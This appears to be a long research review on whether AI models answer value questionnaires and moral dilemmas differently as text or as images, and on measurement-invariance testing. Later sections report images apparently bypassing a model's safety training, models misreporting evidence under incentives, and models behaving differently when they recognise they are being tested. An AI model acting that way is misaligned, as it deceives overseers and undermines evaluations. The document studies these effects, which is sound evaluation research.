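The result also depends on which model writes the description. Gemini answered yes for 98.4% of Claude's descriptions but only 81.2% of GPT-4o's, although both described the same images. Claude's descriptions may have been more flattering. An evaluator who used only one model's descriptions would attribute the effect of its wording to the change from images to text.

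The choice of images matters about as much. GPT-4o responded favorably to 56% of the images for stimulation in the main part of the study and 98% in the comparison with descriptions, which used a different selection of screenshots. Its average score across all ten values was 78.6% in the main part and 95.4% in the comparison. Both sets of answers came from images, so the format cannot explain the increase of almost 17 points. The models are now outdated, but later studies could easily have the same problem if they use only one set of images.

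### Images as context

*Beyond Words* (Yadav, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked World Values Survey questions in typed text and changed only how the prompt indicated the country. One prompt named the country and told the model that it was someone from there. The other contained a picture associated with the country, such as its food or a landmark, and told the model to guess where it came from. The researchers then compared the probability the model gave to each answer with the share of people in that country who chose it, using a similarity score on which 1 means the two distributions are identical.

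One study tested three LLaVA models, with 13, 34 and 72 billion parameters, on ten countries. In all 30 combinations, the average similarity with pictures was within 0.03 of the average with country names. These averages hide large changes on particular topics, so they are not strong evidence that pictures and names are interchangeable. For China, the smallest model's average similarity fell only from 0.55 to 0.52, but its similarity rose by 43.7% on social values and fell by 30.9% on questions about gender and LGBTQ people.

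The researchers tested 15 topics in each of the three models. Pictures made a statistically significant difference in 30 of these 45 tests, when chance alone would produce about two. A similarity score does not show the direction of a change. If 60% of a country's people agree with a statement, the probability that a model answers "agree" could rise from 50% to 70% with almost no effect on its score, because both figures are about equally close to 60%.

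Yadav and colleagues selected pictures whose country LLaVA could identify, so the results do not extend to pictures it cannot place. Only one of the two prompts tells the model to act as a person from the country, so some of the difference between their results may come from that role rather than from the picture.

*Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested which values models attribute to a pictured person. In a second condition, a phrase such as "a person in a Christian church" replaced the picture. Compared with the phrases, pictures improved agreement with human survey data most when they showed a person's religion or economic status. For nationality, the country's name contributed more than the picture. In one comparison with a moral questionnaire, the picture had no effect or made agreement worse in three of four models. The effect of replacing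 words with a picture depends on what the picture has to convey, since a church is often easier to recognise in a photograph than a person's nationality.

Changing the context made little difference in a study of shopping. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models imitate 52 Koreans who had taken part in a 2010 experiment on buying instant noodles. For each of 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift, each model chose a brand and how many packs to buy. The table shows how closely each model's answers followed the human ones across the promotions. A higher correlation means a closer match, as does a lower distance between the two distributions of answers.

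| Prompt | Correlation with human pattern | Distance from human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.707 | 0.285 |
| Image | 0.739 | 0.272 |
| Image and text | 0.750 | 0.274 |

The small differences are less informative than they look. Moon and colleagues describe the image in one place as a display of the promotion and in another as a general picture of a supermarket noodle shelf. According to the second description, only the shopping environment and products changed, and the picture came with a text prompt. If so, the models could read the promotion and the question in every condition, and the study hardly tested whether they understand pictured items.

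The researchers also compared the AI answers with human answers, not the text answers with the image answers. Two sets of answers that each correlate at 0.7 with the human answers could be almost uncorrelated with each other, so the researchers would have to compare the two sets directly to find out whether text and images led to the same choices.

### Images as personas

The noodle study also compared two ways of describing each shopper in typed text. Listing the shopper's attributes in JSON, a structured data format, gave a correlation of 0.800 with the human pattern, compared with 0.720 for the same attributes in ordinary sentences. Changing the text format therefore had a larger effect than adding the picture, so "text" is not a single condition.

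Broomfield, Sharma and Kumar (2025), in *A Thousand Words or An Image*, presented personas in pictures as well as text. They created 40 personas, each with an age, gender, occupation and city, such as a 35-year-old male chef from Paris. Each persona came as a detailed written description, as an image, as an image with a short typed description, and as an image with that short description printed on it. Five models answered 60 questions in character. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which was also one of the five models, rated the answers.

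All five models imitated a persona's way of speaking best when they had the detailed text. But GPT-4o stayed truest to the persona when the words were printed on the image, scoring 3.91, compared with 3.44 for the detailed text and no more than 3.20 for the other two formats. GPT-4o-mini and Pixtral 12B also stayed truest to the persona with printed words. So a model may use a short phrase inside an image more effectively than a long description outside it.

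When GPT-4o judged text-based answers against image-based ones, it preferred the text-based answers at least 98% of the time for every model compared, a much stronger preference than the ratings showed. Detailed text also led to longer and more varied answers, which may have appealed to the judge whether or not they fitted the persona better. Nine human annotators who rated a small sample of GPT-4o's answers favored text less strongly, giving it an average of 3.25, compared with 2.71 to 2.84 for the other formats.

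Broomfield and colleagues left Llama 3.2 90B out of the direct comparison because it refused so often. Refusals may also explain why its ratings fell so sharply when the persona was an image. All 60 questions were typed, and none measures values. The study shows that presenting personas as images changes how well models play them, which would matter if an evaluator used personas as respondents in a values questionnaire.

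### Stories about pictures

Psychologists have used pictures in the Thematic Apperception Test since the 1930s. A person makes up a story about an ambiguous scene, and the psychologist looks for signs of the person's motives and conflicts in the story. In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) gave seven of these pictures to 15 models. They worded the instructions in three ways, and each model wrote three stories for every combination of picture and wording, for a total of 63.

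Four AI models scored the stories from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions. Their scores for 90 example stories had correlated with human experts' scores at 0.60 to 0.68. The 15 models tested did best on understanding why people behave as they do, complex portrayals of people and a coherent sense of self, averaging 6.23 to 6.36. They did worst on handling aggression, self-esteem and commitment to moral standards, averaging 4.92 to 5.54. Dzega and colleagues suggest that safety training may lead models to avoid hostile themes, but note that their experiment cannot distinguish this from an inability to portray them.

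The scores may reflect writing ability more than personality, since newer and larger models generally scored higher. GPT-5 came first with an average of 6.7, but it was also one of the four judges. All four had written stories in the study, so they may have favoured stories like their own.

The wording of the instructions had a significant effect on two of the eight dimensions (p = 0.016 and 0.034), but neither effect would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. Scores depended more on the picture. The picture of a silhouette against a bright window had the lowest overall average, 5.47, and human storytellers also tend to score lower on it.

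The study contains no evidence about invariance between text and images because every story started from a picture. Researchers could test for it by having the same models write stories from written descriptions of the seven scenes. The judges saw the picture along with each story, so they would also need to score both sets of stories without knowing which format had prompted them.

### The missing test

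As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted configural, metric and scalar models to text and image versions of the same values questionnaire, or to have tested its items for differential item functioning (DIF) between the two formats. The closest work uses questions with correct answers. Uebayashi and colleagues model the effect of format on reasoning questions, and Dhar and colleagues test for DIF between languages.

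The language study shows how much a comparison of averages can miss. Dhar and colleagues estimate that, for a model whose ability equals an item's difficulty, translating the item changes the probability of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points on average, and by about 38 points for items with significant DIF. Nobody knows whether depicting a value item in an image has effects of this size.

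Some of the published material could help test invariance, which requires each model's answer to each item in each format, not just averages by model or country. Wang and colleagues name a public repository for ValueGround, Li and colleagues say that their complete code and data are available, and Broomfield and colleagues have released their personas and code. Moon and colleagues used human data that are not public.

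ValueGround is the best starting point because it has matched written and pictured answers for every question. With six models and 13 countries, each question has up to 78 pairs of choices for each set of images. McNemar's test could flag questions on which far more pairs change from "disagree" in words to "agree" in pictures than change in the opposite direction. If other questions on the same topic show no such shift, the pictures for a flagged question are worth checking. But all 78 pairs come from the same six models, so the test would overstate the evidence for a shift.

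This analysis would also concern the values that models attribute to countries. To study the models' own answers, an evaluator could reuse the questions and images but remove the country from the prompt. Each run would need 672 requests, with one written and two pictured versions of 224 questions, so testing several dozen models would be feasible. The images would need new checks because reviewers accepted them as contrasts between two answers, not as complete statements of an opinion.

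## What moral dilemmas shown as scenes have found

In a moral dilemma, a model chooses what it would do itself, so its answers are better evidence of its own values than the predictions about countries in ValueGround. The largest comparison of written and pictured dilemmas is Moral Dilemma Simulation, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in March 2026. When the dilemmas came as images, the number of lives at stake had less effect on the choices of most of the six models tested. Some models also chose more often to harm one person to save others, or to act for their own benefit. The researchers suggest that images trigger something like human intuition, but several simpler explanations have not been ruled out.

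### Text, captions and images

The benchmark has 84,240 samples based on 23 dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to a friend who is in danger. Of these, 2,105 vary only the numbers of lives saved and lost. Another 71,895 vary one feature of the people or the situation at a time, and 10,240 trolley problems vary those numbers together with race, gender and profession.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between typed dilemmas and the model's own captions and transcripts to the extra detail in the captions and transcripts. They attribute the remaining difference, between those captions and the images, to vision.

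In text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act in about 10% of cases when acting saved one life for every ten lost, and in about 60% when acting saved ten for every one lost. With images, it acted in 30–35% of cases whatever the ratio. LLaVA 1.6 34B went from about 10% in text to nearly 100% with images, at every ratio. Most models acted at much the same rates with captions as with text, so the added detail explains little of this change.

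The models answered at temperature zero, so each percentage is a share of samples, not the probability that a model would give that answer to a particular sample. Llama may have said yes to the same third of the pictured dilemmas regardless of the numbers.

Added detail mattered more in the second set, which tested whether models avoid using harm as a means to an end and whether they avoid acting for their own benefit. The table shows how each feature changed the log odds of acting. A negative number means the feature made the model less likely to act.

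| Model and feature | Text | Caption | Image | Change from detail | Change from vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B, harm as a means | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B, benefit to itself | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 | +0.12 | +0.51 |

In text, Llama's odds of acting were 34% lower (e^−0.42 = 0.66) when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect. With images, this reduction disappeared, and the odds were 6% higher. For LLaVA, a benefit to itself lowered the odds of acting by 16% in text but raised them by 58% with images. The researchers attribute 63% of Llama's change and 81% of LLaVA's to vision.

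Images also weakened the models' preferences for some characters over others. In text, the models favoured humans over animals, the young over the old and civilians over criminals, but with images nearly all such preferences shrank towards zero. In the trolley set, the characters' features accounted for 95% of the influences on Qwen3-VL-8B's choices with images, up from 58% with captions. This need not contradict the weaker preferences, because a share can rise when other influences shrink. If the characters' influence stayed at 58 units while everything else fell from 42 units to 3, their share would still rise to 95%.

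Two models changed less than the others, so using images does not inevitably produce the effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash remained sensitive to the numbers when given images, although it was more likely than the other models to act for its own benefit in every format. Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent across formats than the 8B version.

### Slopes and loadings

Llama's flatter curve resembles a lower loading, and LLaVA's jump towards acting resembles a higher intercept. But loadings are estimated from differences between respondents, whereas Yang and colleagues varied the number of lives in the item and plotted each model's answers against that number. If every model refused to act at the worst ratio and agreed to act at the best, the curves would be very steep, but an analyst could not estimate a loading for either item because all the models would have given the same answer to it.

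A slope is more like a score on a construct such as concern for the number of lives. A lower score with images could mean that the model gives less weight to that number when the dilemma is pictured, or that the pictured dilemmas measure this concern less well. The nine dilemmas in the numbers set could supply nine slopes per model in each format, enough items for a factor model, but six models are far too few respondents.

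Percentages near 0 or 100 can also hide a slope. In log odds, Llama's curve rises by about 2.6 in text and 0.2 with images, so it is much flatter with images on this scale too. LLaVA's curve with images is harder to interpret, because a rise from 98% to 99.7% looks flat on a graph but is about as large in log odds as a rise from 27% to 73%.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, fits a curve in which one parameter measures how far the form of a question shifts a model's answers and another measures how sharply the answers change around the point of indifference. Huang used only text, but an evaluator could estimate both parameters for text and for images to see which one changes.

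### The dual-process explanation

Yang and colleagues interpret their results through dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow deliberation. In moral psychology, Joshua Greene and others have linked intuition to refusing to harm people directly, and deliberation to weighing harms against benefits.

The theory that images make models more intuitive fits only half of the pattern. If that theory were right, models should weigh the numbers less when shown images, and most of them did. They should also become more reluctant to use harm as a means, but Llama became less reluctant. GPT-4o-mini changed in the same direction as Llama, from a log odds of −0.02 with captions to +0.15 with images.

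The prompts also asked for only yes or no in all three conditions. This left little room for deliberation in text, so there is no direct evidence that the models reasoned more carefully about typed dilemmas.

People also respond differently to scenes than to text. In *Virtual Morality*, only 10% of participants approved of pushing a man to his death to save others when they read the dilemma, but 63.3% pushed him in virtual reality. A review, *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, describes a trolley experiment in which 95% of choices saved the larger group in virtual reality, compared with 76% in text. Like LLaVA, these people became more willing to act, but they did so to save more lives, whereas LLaVA acted even when doing so killed more people than it saved.

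Format had less effect in traffic dilemmas. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, used both text and realistic scenes to ask people which of two potential victims a car should spare. Across all conditions, participants spared children in about 90% of cases and elderly people in about 10%. In the second of their two studies, realistic scenes made people value the elderly more, but the strong preference for the young remained. Virtual reality is more immersive than a still drawing, so if seeing a scene were enough to erase such preferences, we would expect some sign of it here.

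### Simpler explanations

The table lists other possible causes and what the evidence from Yang and colleagues says about each.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The scene adds detail | Captions gave similar results to text on numbers | Unlikely for numbers, but part of the other changes |
| Models misread the words | Transcripts were at least 95% accurate in the numbers set | Unlikely there, less clear for trolley problems |
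| Printed words have less influence than typed ones | No condition separated the words from the scene | Open |
| Game-style drawings make harm seem less serious | All images used one style | Open |
| Models refuse less often with images | Gemini refused in about 1% of cases or fewer | Too rare to matter for Gemini |
| Models tend to say yes to images | Yes means acting in all the published examples | Open |

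In the caption condition, the prompt told the model to describe the consequences and the moral conflict, so the model had already worked through the dilemma in words before it answered. In the image condition, it had to answer at once. Some of the difference attributed to vision may therefore come from writing the description first. An evaluator could check this by having the model write the same description and then answer with the image still in view.

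The transcription check is also weaker than it first appears. On the trolley problems, the transcripts were only 84% similar to the original text for Llama and 67% for GPT-4o-mini. These scores include refusals to transcribe, for which the researchers supplied the correct text in the caption condition. A transcript can also score high despite a serious mistake. For example, in a dilemma that compares 7 deaths with 70, a transcript that dropped the zero would still be more than 99% accurate.

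The most important gap is that the images changed two things at once, replacing typed words with printed ones and adding a scene. Wealth, fitness and education appear only in the words, not in the drawings. Yet images weakened preferences in nearly all categories, which suggests that printed words had less influence than typed ones.

Four conditions would separate the two changes. Suppose moving from the worst ratio to the best raises the share of yes answers by these amounts:

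| | No scene | Scene |
|---|---|---|
| Typed words | 50 points | 45 points |
| Printed words | 15 points | 5 points |

In this invented example, printing the words causes most of the loss, and the scene adds only 5 to 10 points.

A typed dilemma next to a blank image would be another useful control. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that an empty image clearly changed how readily models refused requests in 17 of 22 settings, making refusal more likely in some and less likely in others. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) found that adding photographs to a word-rating task that didn't need them made models' ratings less like human ratings, especially when what the photograph showed was incidental to the word.

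The caption condition can't rule out an effect of the drawing style. Its prompt prohibited phrases like "The image shows", so the captions probably left out that the scene looked like a game. If a model gives less weight to harm to game characters, the difference would be mistaken for an effect of vision.

Refusals are less of a concern, at least for Gemini, because its refusal rate changed too little to have much effect on the main results. The rate fell from 1.06% in text to 0.51% with images in the second set, and from 0.55% to 0.06% on the trolley problems. Yang and colleagues argue from these drops that images bypass Gemini's safety training. They reported refusal rates only for Gemini, and they had turned its adjustable safety filters off.

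### The tendency to say yes

Response bias is a more serious problem, especially for LLaVA. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller, older LLaVA model answered yes more than 90% of the time on three image benchmarks where yes was correct only about half the time. The same bias could explain why LLaVA 1.6 chose to act in nearly every dilemma shown as an image. It would not explain Llama's results, since Llama mostly answered no to the images.

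Reverse-keyed questions would test whether LLaVA prefers to act or just tends to say yes. If it said yes 98% of the time both to "Will you press the button?" and to "Will you leave the button alone?", it would choose to act in half of all cases across the two questions, which would show no preference for acting.

Even this test can miss a bias. Huang gave 20 written dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations, and varied the wording, the order of the options and their labels. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off, seemed almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question. But when neutral labels such as A and B replaced yes and no, its bias toward the affirmative answer was 0.42 out of a maximum of 1.

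Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had another model classify them. Two families of judge models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both had scored. The results also correlated with ratings of how acceptable each action was (median 0.87). Evaluators could use the same method with pictured dilemmas to avoid the yes-or-no format.

### A dilemma from a video game

Another study, *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that images made models less willing to cause harm. It used scenes from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids. In one dilemma, the model plays an android who can shoot another android to get information that would help protect people. The researchers started with a text version and added dialogue, images or both. The final condition used the full game scenario, which also includes the preceding story and the model's memory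 of it. The table shows how often seven models chose to shoot, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Model | Text | Dialogue added | Images added | Both added | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 38 | 7 | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29 | 20 | 27 | 53 | 17 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 58 | 14 | 41 | 39 | 39 |
| GLM-4.5V | 77 | 27 | 14 | 31 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
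| o3 | 87 | 64 | 40 | 18 | 0 |

Adding images lowered the percentage for every model, from an average of 45% to 21%. Adding dialogue alone lowered it to 19%. Much of the change may therefore come from a richer story rather than from vision. A preference for the first or last option is unlikely to explain the drop, because Li and colleagues presented the options in every order equally often.

This result also counts against a simple version of the dual-process explanation. Images cut o3's percentage by more than half, even though o3 reasons before it answers. If images worked by shortening deliberation, we might expect them to affect a reasoning model less. But the result comes from a single dilemma with an android as the victim, so we can't infer from it how images would affect decisions about people.

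*Read, Then Shade?* (2026) also found less misconduct with images. Models that had an incentive to misreport evidence did so 14 percentage points less often when the evidence was an image than when it was text. However, the study counted a misreport only if it exactly matched the false answer the incentive called for, so the gap may have arisen because models found that answer harder to work out from an image.

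Li and colleagues published their results in November 2026, but the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. No published study appears to have compared typed and pictured moral dilemmas on the much more capable models released in the second half of 2026, so it is not known whether these models still answer differently when a dilemma comes as an image.

### Typed actions in pictured settings

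*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) pairs 8,444 images with 21,977 typed actions, several for each image. People rated how acceptable each action was from 1 to 5 and said whether their judgement relied on the text, the image or both. For example, accepting an open bottle of water from a stranger may sound unwise, but less so if the image shows an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place.

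Park and colleagues tested whether models ranked two actions for the same image in the same order as people did. They used only pairs whose average human ratings differed by at least one point. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, matched the human order for 53–62% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Individual human raters agreed with the other raters' order 71.8% of the time.

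Each model was 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate when the two judgements relied on different sources of evidence. A difference in intercepts could produce this pattern. Suppose people rate a text-based action 3.0 and an image-based one 4.0, and a model gives the same ratings as people except that it rates every image-based action 1.5 points too low. The model would rate the second action 2.5 and put the two in the wrong order, but it would still rank two image-based actions correctly.

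The gap may have other causes. Accuracy was relatively high, at 60–70%, for pairs in which one judgement relied on text and the other on both sources. Park and colleagues suggest that these pairs were easier because the text-based actions tended to have extreme ratings. To isolate the effect of the evidence source, an evaluator would need to compare pairs with equally large differences in human ratings. All the items mix text and images, so the study also can't isolate the effect of changing an item's format.

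The models often seemed to judge the typed action without using the image. When people had relied on the image, alone or with the text, 54–79% of the models' explanations relied only on the text or on no clear evidence. An AI model made these classifications and agreed with human annotators on 71.5% of a sample. In a separate test, replacing the image with a grey patch often left a model's rating unchanged, even when its explanation had appeared to depend on the image.

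This result could be reconciled with Moral Dilemma Simulation, where images appeared to outweigh the numbers, if these models gave more weight to typed words than to anything in an image. Moral Dilemma Simulation printed its numbers on the image, while MM-SCALE presented its actions as typed text.

### Typed and printed arguments

*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 23 open models would change their moral judgements when pressed with, for example, misleading arguments or repeated disagreement, while the moral situation stayed the same. The test used Moralise, a benchmark of paired images and text that covers 13 moral topics, with judgements labelled by human experts.

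On average, the models changed 40.3% of their judgements. Changes to the text or conversation reversed about 55% of judgements, compared with about 19% for changes to the image. These averages cover different kinds of pressure, so they do not isolate the effect of format. One pair of tests gives a better comparison because it used the same kind of misleading argument in both formats. Typed arguments reversed about 43% of judgements, and arguments printed on the image reversed about 25%.

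Poor reading explains some of this difference. Printed arguments changed only 3–5% of LLaVA 1.5 7B's judgements, and Liu and colleagues attribute the apparent stability of such older models to weak vision. But typed words do not always have more influence than words in an image. In the earlier experiment on contradictory passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a passage much more often when it came as an image.

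Larger models were not consistently more stable. Printed arguments changed about 35% of the judgements made by the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, but about 27% of those made by the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger Qwen model's advantage in Moral Dilemma Simulation may therefore not extend to other tests.

The study also lacks a baseline for irrelevant text. Shaw and colleagues found that even descriptions of a picnic or a foul smell can change moral choices, so some of these reversals might have happened with any extra text. Adding a neutral passage as long as the argument, typed in one condition and printed on the image in another, would show how much of the effect comes from the argument's content.

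## What a failure of invariance would imply

Suppose an evaluator gives the helping questionnaire to a large panel of AI models in text and in pictures, and scalar invariance fails. Many methodologists would say that the evaluator can't compare the two average scores. Getting from the failed test to that conclusion takes four premises:

- The intercepts or thresholds really differ between formats, so the failure didn't come from chance or an unsuitable statistical model.
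- When they differ, a gap between the average scores mixes a change in willingness with a change in how the items work.
- The evaluator has no sound way to separate the two.
- The evaluator wants to know about willingness, and not only about the answers to these particular items.

The expected answer is the intercept plus the loading times η, so the mixing follows by arithmetic. Critics of invariance testing have challenged all the other premises.

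### The case for requiring invariance

Lin requires scalar invariance, or threshold invariance for ordered answers, before anyone interprets a direct comparison between human and AI scores. For comparisons between AI models, versions or systematically varied prompts, Lin says only that invariance "may need to be established". Text and picture versions of a questionnaire are a systematic variation of the prompt, so the weaker wording applies to them.

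Sühr and colleagues are stricter, calling invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. If it fails, they argue, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. They also object to giving human tests to AI at all. In their view, treating an AI model's score on a human personality test as a measurement of personality is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing the number describes. It is like strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm and treating any number it may display as a pulse. They want researchers to build tests around the ways AI models actually differ.

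A questionnaire designed for AI, such as one about needless refusals, might suit AI models much better than one about extraversion, but its items could still work differently as pictures than as text.

Experiments offer some support for the strict view. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) reports five. In one, people answered questions about either the meaning of life or the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense word. When the analysis treated the two sets of answers as coming from the same questionnaire, invariance failed badly, as it should. But an earlier analysis of such an experiment found that invariance held, so the result can depend on how the analyst runs the test.

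### The case against

The best-known critics, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, study values across countries. In *Non-Invariance?* (2021), they argue that much non-invariance comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed endpoints rather than from differences in how people understand the questions. Two yes-or-no items that each get 50% yes answers can have a covariance of up to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both rise to 95%, the maximum falls to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Suppose pictures make AI models much more willing to help, and two of the four items reach 95% while the other two don't. A linear analysis will show that the loadings have changed relative to each other, although every item still means the same thing.

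Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that this objection ignores the statistical models for ordered answers described earlier, which treat the endpoint as a threshold and can allow for the ceiling. *Against the Mainstream*, the critics' rejoinder, maintains that non-invariance is an artefact of differences in means, but it mainly criticises the conventional form of multi-group analysis. An evaluator of AI models can avoid most of the problem by using a threshold model and including some requests that few AI models would grant, since no statistical method will help if every AI model grants every request.

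In a response that appears in Rudnev's *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel objects to treating "internal coherence" as the main criterion for a good measure. He thinks "external linkages", or whether a score relates to other variables as theory predicts, should count for more than whether the items relate to one another in the same way everywhere.

Meuleman and colleagues answer that this kind of outside validation already assumes comparable scores. Fischer, Karl and colleagues, in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, accept that relying narrowly on invariance tests can mislead, but they add that finding the expected correlations doesn't exclude bias. For example, suppose text and picture questionnaire scores each correlate at 0.6 with how often AI models help in real tasks. Both correlations could be 0.6 even if pictures falsely added 0.4 to every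 score. The outside evidence supports ranking models within each format, but it can't show that the picture scores are too high.

A more demanding outside check would compare what the scores predict in each format. If AI models that score 3.8 in text help in 70% of tasks, and models that score 3.8 in pictures help in 55% of the same tasks, a score of 3.8 doesn't mean the same thing in both formats.

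The critics also question whether a latent variable is needed. According to Meuleman and colleagues, Welzel and his co-authors treat value scores as formative, meaning that the items define the score. A cost-of-living index is formative because it combines the prices of bread and rent without assuming that a hidden quantity causes both. The usual measurement model is reflective, meaning that the latent variable is supposed to cause the answers. Meuleman and colleagues find the theoretical case for formative values insufficient. For AI, though, an evaluator can choose a formative score, such as the share of 40 listed requests that a model grants. Comparing that share across formats requires matching content but not equal loadings.

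The most radical objection is that an average difference can be meaningful even when every item changes by a different amount. Medical researchers report the average effect of a drug even though patients respond differently to it. Likewise, if pictures raise the answers to the four helping items by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the average rise is 0.3, and researchers can report that without invariance. Removing the last item because it changed most might discard a real effect.

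The evaluator can then treat the disagreement between items as a source of uncertainty. The four rises have a standard deviation of 0.26. If these items are a sample of the helping requests the evaluator could have used, the average rise has a standard error of 0.26/√4 = 0.13. The evaluator could reduce this error by adding items, but not by testing more AI models.

Both sides have a point, because they are defending different claims. Matched items and enough data are sufficient to show that answers to these four items are 0.3 higher with pictures than with text. Concluding that AI models are more willing to help strangers they can see also requires a reason to believe that the items measure willingness to help in the same way in both formats, and the critics don't give one.

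### Stable rankings and shifting levels

The dispute has now entered AI evaluation. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 AI models on 224 written situations, each with two legitimate options. One set of items contrasts sacred with secular values, and the other contrasts obedience with "emancipative" values such as autonomy and equality. Didenko and colleagues note that Welzel's survey index, on which the emancipative items are based, lacks invariance across countries even among people. They therefore set scalar invariance aside and ask whether the models keep the same order when the role, topic, language or sampling temperature changes.

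The rankings agreed more than chance would predict in every comparison, but the scores changed a lot. On average, the AI models chose the secular or emancipative option 79.7% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but only 57.3% of the time when acting as an agent. Didenko and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report scores together with the mix of roles and topics that produced them. Each role had its own items, so the items, rather than the role, may explain some of the 22-point gap.

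Beating chance is also a weak test, because models can still change rank a lot between roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but several models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places, and one, T-lite, ranged from 19th to 4th on the emancipative items.

Response bias could account for some of the stability that remains. The main experiment never swapped the order of the options, and the secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 items that an automatic check could classify. A model that favours second options would score high whatever the role or topic. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that its records are too incomplete to rule out subtle ones. If that preference changed when the options were shown as pictures, rankings that looked stable in text could change too.

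### Five explanations of a failure

*Don't let MI be misunderstood* proposes trying to explain why an invariance test failed, which is more useful than treating the failure as a ban on further analysis. Non-invariance between text and pictures has at least five possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The AI model misperceived the picture | It describes the scene wrongly, and adding a correct description removes the difference |
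| The picture asked something else | It describes the scene correctly, and a full written description without the picture produces the same change |
| Response bias changed | Agreement rises on forward- and reverse-keyed items alike, or choices follow a position or label when the evaluator swaps the options |
| The model's values depend on format | The change survives the other checks, recurs with new pictures and appears in what the model does when requests arrive as images |
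| There was no stable value to measure | Rewording the sentences or redrawing the pictures changes the answers as much as switching format does |

Several explanations may be true at once. If pictures raise the average answer by 0.5, misread scenes might account for 0.2, an added detail for 0.2 and bias for 0.1. The evaluator therefore needs to estimate each contribution and shouldn't stop at the first one found. The reversals that Wang and colleagues found in ValueGround, for instance, could result from the first three explanations together.

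Misperception should be checked early. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared AI models' ability to describe cultural concepts in text with their ability to recognise the same concepts in images. Every model tested was much worse at recognition, and larger models didn't close the gap. Moving from the 4-billion- to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 added about 29 points to description but only 11 to recognition. For Qwen3-VL, moving from 4 to 32 billion parameters added 21 points to description and fewer than 2 to recognition. An AI model may therefore know what a custom means to people but fail to recognise it in a picture.

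Different answers to words and pictures could mean that a model's values depend on format or that it has no stable value. Only the first explanation predicts consistent answers within each format. Suppose a model averages 3.6 on ten typed requests and 3.1 on the matching pictures. If three rewordings of the typed requests average 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and new pictures also stay near 3.1, the model has a consistent tendency in each format. If the rewordings average 2.9, 3.5 and 4.2, the questionnaire scores don't show a stable tendency even in text.

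AI models may also recognise a test more readily in one format than in the other, and behave better when they do, though this is still only a conjecture. A comic-style drawing of a runaway trolley may look more like a test than a typed request for advice, while a screenshot of an ordinary inbox may look less like one than a typed multiple-choice question.

Research on text makes the conjecture somewhat plausible. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading AI models distinguish records of evaluations from records of ordinary use well above chance. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found a weaker ability in 37 open models, and much of it depended on the layout of the prompt. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, so guessing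 gives 0.5. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on the standard material, but only 0.508 when the tests and the ordinary conversations each included both test-style and casual prompts. It had apparently learned to recognize the style of benchmarks rather than whether it was being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns of the same confusion in methods for detecting test awareness from a model's internal activity.

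The effect on behaviour is less clear, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Nayan and colleagues found that 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it at least as much, to 12.2%.

None of these experiments used images. An evaluator could test the conjecture with four versions of each item: typed and pictured, each in an obvious test style and in a realistic one. If the model's answers to typed and pictured items differ only in the obvious test style, then the model recognizing the test is a better explanation than the format.

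### What follows for four uses

Whether a failure matters depends on what the evaluator wants to do with the scores.

| Use | Structure differs | Loadings differ | Intercepts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking AI models | The two formats rank models on different attributes | Rankings within a format can stand, but one format separates models less clearly | Rankings within a format can stand, but not rankings that mix formats |
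| Tracking one model over time | Stay with one format | Compare the size of changes only within a format | Stay with one format, or overlap the two when switching |
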